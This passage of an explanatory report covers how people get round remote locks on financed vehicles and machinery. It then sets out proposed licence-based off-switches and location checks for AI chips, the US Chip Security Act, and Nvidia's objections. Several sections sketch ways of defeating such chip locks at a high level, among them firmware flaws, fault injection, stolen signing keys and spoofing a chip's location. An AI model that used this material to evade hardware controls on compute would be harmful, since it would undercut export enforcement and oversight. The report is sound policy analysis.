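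Evidence from the used-machine trade is weaker. iMachineMall, which sells Chinese construction machinery, lists missing unlock codes among the faults that dishonest exporters hide from foreign buyers, but the company is warning customers about its competitors and gives no numbers.

There doesn't seem to be a published tampering rate for pay-as-you-go solar systems, financed phones or starter interrupters. The Uganda experiment provides indirect evidence for solar systems, because the lock raised repayment by 11 percentage points, which would have been unlikely if every household had known a cheap way around it. But the records of how long systems stayed locked don't show how common tampering was, since a household that had secretly bypassed its lock might appear in them as being without power.

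RNTF's *GPS Jammers Essential Tools for UK Car Theft Enterprise* (2021) cites a Mexican government finding that thieves used GPS jammers in 85% of truck thefts. This figure doesn't show what share of owners tampered with their trucks, because most trucks are never stolen and the thieves were probably trying to avoid being tracked.

A manufacturer could estimate a real rate by inspecting machines that have stopped reporting. Say that it has 10,000 financed machines, and 500 of their terminals have been silent for a month. Some will be out of coverage or have a flat battery. If inspectors visit 50 of the silent machines at random and find tampering on 10, the estimate is

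500 × 10/50 = 100 machines

or 1% of the total. This would still miss machines on which someone had disabled the lock but left the terminal reporting normally. The manufacturer would need to inspect some of those as well, and it has little reason to publish the answer if the answer is embarrassing.

### Time, value and repeatability

Anyone who has a machine can keep trying to unlock it until somebody takes it back, so a lock may only need to last until help arrives. Construction Equipment's *Titan Breaks New Mexico Theft Ring* describes three thieves who stole a backhoe protected by a tracker with a disabling function. They got it running, but a job that normally takes 20 minutes took them an hour and a half. Meanwhile, silent alarms alerted the owner's staff and the police, who had an extra 70 minutes to respond and stopped the machine less than a mile from the site. The same delay would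 not have helped with the combines in Chechnya, because nobody was coming to recover them.

The more a machine is worth, the more its owner can justify spending on a bypass. If Zhang's truck could earn 3,000 yuan a day after running costs (an assumed figure), it would earn back the 15,000-yuan fee in five working days. Nobody would pay that much to unlock a phone locked over a 400-yuan loan. Cheap devices are still vulnerable, though, if one person can develop a bypass and sell it to thousands of owners.

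The cost for each machine is roughly

F/N + c

where F is the cost of developing the bypass, N is the number of machines it works on and c is the cost of applying it once. If development costs 600,000 yuan and each use costs 1,000, unlocking a single truck costs 601,000 yuan. Spread over 100 trucks, the cost falls to 7,000 each, slightly less than Gong paid. A manufacturer can push the cost back up by giving each machine its own secret key, so that breaking into one doesn't open the rest. This works only if the bypass depends on the key. It doesn't help if an unlocker can remove the same part from every truck.

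A bypass is also less useful to an owner who still needs the manufacturer. A household with a few solar lamps can manage without the seller for years, but a pump truck needs parts and repairs, and a Starlink terminal needs continuous service from SpaceX. A bypass may also make the machine harder to sell, because a careful buyer will ask why the tracking unit is missing.

### A lone borrower and a buyer with engineers

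A borrower acting alone usually has one machine, no spare parts and a lender who knows their name. A failed attempt to unlock the machine could break it and leave the borrower with the same debt. Many borrowers will therefore pay what they owe, complain or give the machine up. Xu's customers could instead pay him to unlock their trucks, which they didn't know how to do themselves. Prosecuting him made sense for Zoomlion because one conviction stopped a man who could have unlocked many more trucks.

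Organised thieves can plan from the start to avoid remote disabling. OCCRP's *Gang Rents Bulldozers in Germany, Then Sells them Abroad* quotes Hagen Stamm, a private detective, on thieves who posed as construction companies to rent machines, or found a buyer first and then stole machines on Saturday nights, when firms were closed. They removed the main tracker, and the machine was in another country by the time its owner noticed the loss.

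A buyer with engineers and several identical machines can also ruin one while learning how its lock works, then apply that knowledge to the others and use the ruined machine for parts. The people who took the combines from Melitopol reportedly looked for consultants with such skills. Such a buyer doesn't care about the warranty and may be beyond the reach of courts in the seller's country, but still can't easily replace a continuing supply that only the seller provides, such as satellite service or specialised spare parts.

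## What would remote disabling of AI chips involve?

The published proposals would make an AI chip stop or slow down unless an authority kept renewing its permission to run. Researchers have described two fairly detailed designs, but nobody has shown that any AI chip on sale works this way. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Congress was preparing to pass in December 2026, is mainly about checking where exported chips are. Its published wording does not require the ability to disable them.

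AI chips are the processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia is the leading seller.

### Why disable a chip?

The most immediate reason for disabling AI chips remotely is smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but smugglers can buy the chips elsewhere and ship them on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

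Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow, saying the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to one buyer, Megaspeed of Singapore, but computers containing its chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating.

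His testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had strong reasons to deny it, but it gives no total. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 in *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet supporting the bill of that name. It puts their value at $5–7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. Any such estimate relies on indirect evidence, so the true number could be quite different.

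Refusing to sell to a suspect buyer does not affect chips the buyer already has. If those chips needed regularly renewed licences to run, an authority could still disable the chips, even if they had been resold several times or stolen.

Some researchers also want a way to halt dangerous AI development. A laboratory might discover, for example, that a common training method produces AI systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. A regulator could then withhold licences while it worked out what to do. This would affect legitimate owners' chips, so it requires much more authority than disabling smuggled ones.

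A disabling system aimed only at smuggled chips would not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from a data centre in another country, where the chips are permitted to be. To prevent this, the authority would have to know who was using the chips as well as who owned them.

### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing is a proposed scheme in which an AI chip does a set amount of work and then needs a new signed licence to continue. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can carry messages between the chip and the licensing authority. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) chose a licence that expires because a stop command can't reliably reach a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

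Petrie's design works like this:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number, and the owner sends it to the authority.
2. The authority decides whether the owner may keep using the chip. If so, it issues a licence for that number and signs it with a private key, a secret that only the authority holds.
3. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them.
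4. If the signature is valid and the licence matches the number, the chip adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. The chip counts its work and subtracts it from the allowance. At zero, it stops until a new licence arrives.

The fresh number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. An old licence has a valid signature but the wrong number, so the chip rejects it. Petrie uses numbers of 128 bits, which are so large that repeats are not a realistic worry. Suppose a million chips, each with 1,000 separate locks, receive two licences per lock every day for five years. That is 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matches any of the old ones is about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie counts ten times as many licences and gets 1 in 10^25.)

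A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its performance. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would do the work of 100, which is too little to train a large model but might let the owner save files and request a renewal. The proposal resembles Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks processor features when the customer pays for them.

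The hardest part is the decision in step 2. A signature proves that the authority approved the licence, but a smuggler might have got that approval by applying in the name of a respectable company. The authority would still need inspectors to count the chips in data centres. If some were missing, it could stop licensing those chips.

### How long should a licence last?

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and each licence covers 10^21 operations. If the chip works constantly, the licence lasts

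10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

An owner with 10,000 of these chips would need

10,000 ÷ 11.6 ≈ 860 licences a day

A server could easily issue that many licences. If each chip had 1,000 locks that each needed a licence, as in the earlier example, the total would be about 860,000 a day, or ten a second. A server could manage that too, but officials couldn't review each request, so people would have to set the rules and let software approve the requests.

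In Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. After a power cut, all 10,000 chips would need new licences before the data centre could resume work.

The length of a licence also determines how quickly an authority could halt dangerous training. If it stopped issuing licences today, chips with staggered renewal dates would have about half their allowance left on average. Together, the 10,000 chips could still perform

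10,000 × 10^21 × ½ = 5 × 10^24 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. So the owner could still do half that much training after the authority had called a halt. Licences a tenth as long would reduce this to 5 × 10^23 operations, but a chip with a fresh licence would then stop 28 hours after the owner lost contact with the authority. Samsung's customers face the same trade-off when they set the offline timer on a financed phone.

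### Firmware on existing chips

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) had earlier proposed adding the licensing mechanism to existing chips through a firmware update.

This version would normally use licence IDs instead of fresh numbers. The chip would accept only an ID higher than the last one it had used. If it had no secure place to record old IDs, it would fall back on fresh numbers. The chip would also count clock cycles instead of operations, because cycles closely track how long someone has used it. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at an assumed two billion cycles a second.

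The design needs three hardware features. The chip must reject firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed. It must also block a return to older firmware that lacks the licensing mechanism. Finally, it needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't alter. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 chip has all three features, but doesn't show how much of the secure memory is free.

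Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licences. With 100 spare bits and one bit per licence, a chip could use 100 licences. If each lasted 11.6 days, they would last about three years in total, and every restart would use up another licence. The authority could issue longer licences to compensate, but then it would take longer to stop a chip.

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the update could reach chips within a year. This is much faster than designing a new chip, but someone has to install the update on chips already sold. A government could order owners to install it, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. A smuggler who already has chips and doesn't intend to deal with Nvidia again would keep the old firmware.

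Even on updated chips, one bad firmware release could defeat the scheme. If a signed version had a flaw that let users bypass the licence check, a chip last updated before the flaw was fixed could keep running that version indefinitely. Owners could also save up unused licences in case the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the authority ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing new ones.

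### Thousands of locks in new chips

The firmware design depends on a few security components, and an attacker with good laboratory equipment might bypass one of them. With Petrie's embedded off-switches, the manufacturer would spread the protection across the chip by building in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each with its own licence check and allowance.

Each block would also do a small job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data within the chip. If its allowance ran out, the block would stop doing that job, and the chip's results would be wrong. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

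Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

An attacker might try to make a block skip its check by disturbing the voltage or aiming a laser at it. This is unreliable even against one circuit, and here it would have to work on thousands. An attacker could also use a beam of ions to cut and rewire circuits, but parts of the newest chips are too small for most such tools to edit accurately. A more worrying possibility is that someone involved in designing or making the chip could secretly weaken every block. Petrie suggests auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

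None of this would affect chips already sold, because nobody can add the blocks later.

| | Firmware version (2024) | Embedded off-switches (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | Signed firmware, protection against older versions, secure memory | Thousands of new circuits in each chip |
| Chips already sold | Covered if the owner installs the update | Not covered |
| Time to deploy | About a year, by Petrie's estimate | Years to design and make, then longer to replace old chips |
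| Main technical weakness | A single flaw or physical bypass may be enough | A fault or sabotage in the design could affect every block |
| Public key for checking licences | In the firmware, so an update could change it | Built into the circuit, so nobody can change it |

### Stolen keys, lost keys and broken links

Both designs depend on the authority's private key. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences that the chips would accept as real. Petrie's main protection is to require several organisations, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence. The 2025 paper adds special hardware for storing keys and uses separate keys for different batches of chips, so that stealing one key would expose only one batch.

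Theft of the signing key would probably do more damage to the embedded design. With the firmware version, the manufacturer could release an update containing a new public key, although people using forged licences would have no reason to install it. An embedded off-switch has its public keys built into the chip, so the chip would keep accepting forged licences for as long as it worked.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, no one could issue licences and, as Petrie acknowledges, the chips would be permanently disabled. The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, with strict control over who can enter the buildings that hold them.

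These protections can conflict, because each backup is another copy that could be stolen. If any two of three organisations must sign, a thief needs two keys instead of one, but losing two keys would stop every chip. Two organisations could also stop the chips deliberately by refusing to sign.

A broken network link is easier to deal with, because the designs don't need a permanent connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to find another way to send messages. Owners could send them by satellite or carry them on a storage device. For chips that are never connected to the internet, an owner could request licences by email from another computer.

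### How close are these designs to use?

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari gave a lower rating, "speculative", to multi-party approval of training runs, which relies on signatures from several organisations. The ratings are based on published work, not tests on chips, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

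Ansari quotes an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A firmware version might arrive sooner, since Ansari considers licensing based on existing commercial security features "near-term". However, Petrie's one-year estimate dates from 2024, and the lack of any law or customer demanding such a mechanism may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

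Ansari also points out that many governments would object to another country having the power to switch off their data centres. Sharing that power among several countries might make it more acceptable, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

### Checking where a chip is

The leading method of location verification measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres from the server.

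If a company says its chips are in Singapore, a server there can test the claim by timing their replies. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection. A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network can also delay a nearby chip. The Center for AI Safety says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles.

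The chip signs its answer with its own secret key so that another computer can't reply for it. An attacker who extracted the key could install it in a computer in Singapore and move the chip to Shanghai. The check shows where the key is, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of the key.

Ansari rates the software version as near-term, and the Center for AI Safety says prototypes already work on the H100. Ansari also cites an estimate of its cost, which is less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

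Nvidia's trade association called requirements to track chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account. In December 2025 Nvidia announced, and may have begun selling, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. This makes Foster's account easier to believe, though customers who choose to use the tool aren't trying to hide their chips.

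A location check can show that a chip has stopped responding from where it should be, which gives investigators somewhere to start. It can't stop a smuggled chip or find one that is still in its box. A seller could combine location checks with remote disabling through "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. Some Japanese machine tools already lock in a similar way when their owners move them.

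### Does the Chip Security Act require a kill switch?

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use "chip security mechanisms" to detect smuggling. Senators introduced it in May 2025, and there is a matching bill in the House of Representatives. The mechanisms need not be inside the chip. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities.

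A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which quotes from the bill, the Commerce Department would have a year after it became law, up from 180 days in the original version, to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Exporters would also have to report cases where the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including signs of tampering.

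Inspections could satisfy the basic requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced. Someone with notice could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The criticism is reasonable, and Huang's account of inspectors who could not see all the boxes suggests that even a seller with a strong interest in looking can be kept out.

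None of the provisions Rehman quotes requires a power to disable chips. The Center for AI Safety also quotes a clause saying the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fact sheet says the bill forbids kill switches, but the quoted clause only prevents the government from using this law to demand one. Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law.

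The fact sheet predates the March 2026 version of the bill, so it can't show what the final law will contain. The clause matters because the revised bill defines security mechanisms broadly and would let the Commerce Department require "enhanced" ones later. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them. Without the clause, officials might argue that an off-switch was one of the enhanced mechanisms.

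By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders had already agreed to add three of them, including this one, and expected to publish the text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Chinese government had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

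The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate American bill from July 2026, is easy to confuse with this one. It concerns shutting down the AI models that developers run and would not give anyone control over chips after they are sold.

### Nvidia's objections

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited American proposals to track exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Nobody has published evidence that anyone can disable an H20 remotely.

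A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a blog post against backdoors, kill switches and spyware. He argued that a kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that building one into American chips would destroy trust in them. He also rejected comparisons with features like finding or wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses to turn those on.

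Reber compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. American subprime lenders have financed cars on roughly those terms for more than twenty years, although their devices block the starter, not the brakes. Customers with few alternatives will therefore accept such a switch, but Nvidia's customers have more bargaining power, and some of them could eventually buy Chinese chips instead.

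His other comparison was with the Clipper Chip, which the American government promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. The government held copies of the keys and could listen in. Researchers found flaws in the chip, the public objected, and the government gave up the project.

The Center for AI Safety replies in a fact sheet that location checks, unlike the Clipper Chip, need only a software update and can't read a chip's data, and that companies would run them openly instead of through a secret government programme. The software also couldn't slow a chip or turn it off. This is a good answer for location checks, which are all that the Center defends there.

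This defence works less well for embedded off-switches, which do require new circuits and do stop the chip. An off-switch would not need to read the owner's data, so it avoids what most people disliked about the Clipper Chip. But both depend on an outside organisation keeping its keys safe, and Petrie's own list of attacks shows how much harm a theft or loss could do. Reber's objection to central control is strongest here. Putting 10,000 locks on every chip makes the chip harder to attack, but the same few keys open all the locks. Safeguards such as approval by several parties would reduce the risk but not remove it.

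Nvidia also has a financial interest in the outcome. It gets paid for a chip wherever the chip ends up, and it could lose sales if buyers feared a switch, even a perfectly secure one. Its security argument may still be right, but its public doubts about tracking deserve less weight than its engineers' private view, if Foster has described that view accurately.

### How AI chips differ from cars and tractors

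Large companies own most AI chips, so a licensing authority would deal with far fewer customers than a car lender does. A company with 10,000 chips can assign staff to request renewals and can reach someone senior if a licence fails to arrive, whereas a borrower whose car won't start may have only a helpline. But ownership records become less reliable as chips pass between companies, and Huang said that smuggled chips had passed through several.

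AI chips usually run in data centres, where they need a great deal of electricity, cooling and network capacity. This makes a large group of them harder to hide than a stolen combine, and inspectors can count them in one place. Disabling a chip is safer than cutting a car's engine because there is no driver to endanger, but it would harm whoever relies on the data centre, which could include a hospital or bank that has no dealings with the licensing authority.

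During training, thousands of chips in a data centre work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so one stopped chip can also hold up the rest until the operator's software replaces it. With the 860 renewals a day in the earlier example, a failure rate of 0.1% would stop roughly one chip a day. Operators already plan for broken chips and save their progress regularly, so this might delay them only slightly. If a fault at the authority blocked every renewal, the disruption would be far worse.

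The chips' value makes bypassing the lock more attractive. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion and no government behind it. That budget would allow $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, at least twice what a chip costs, but only about $7,000 per chip for the 140,000 that smugglers are estimated to have taken to China in 2024. A bypass that works on every chip would therefore be very valuable, so Petrie's 2025 design tries to make the attacker repeat thousands of delicate changes on each one.

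A government could justify spending more than the chips' market price if it had no other way to get them. It could work openly, without fear of the police, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the encryption. It might also have people inside the companies that design or manufacture the chips. Petrie includes governments among the attackers but calls this the "ambitious" case.
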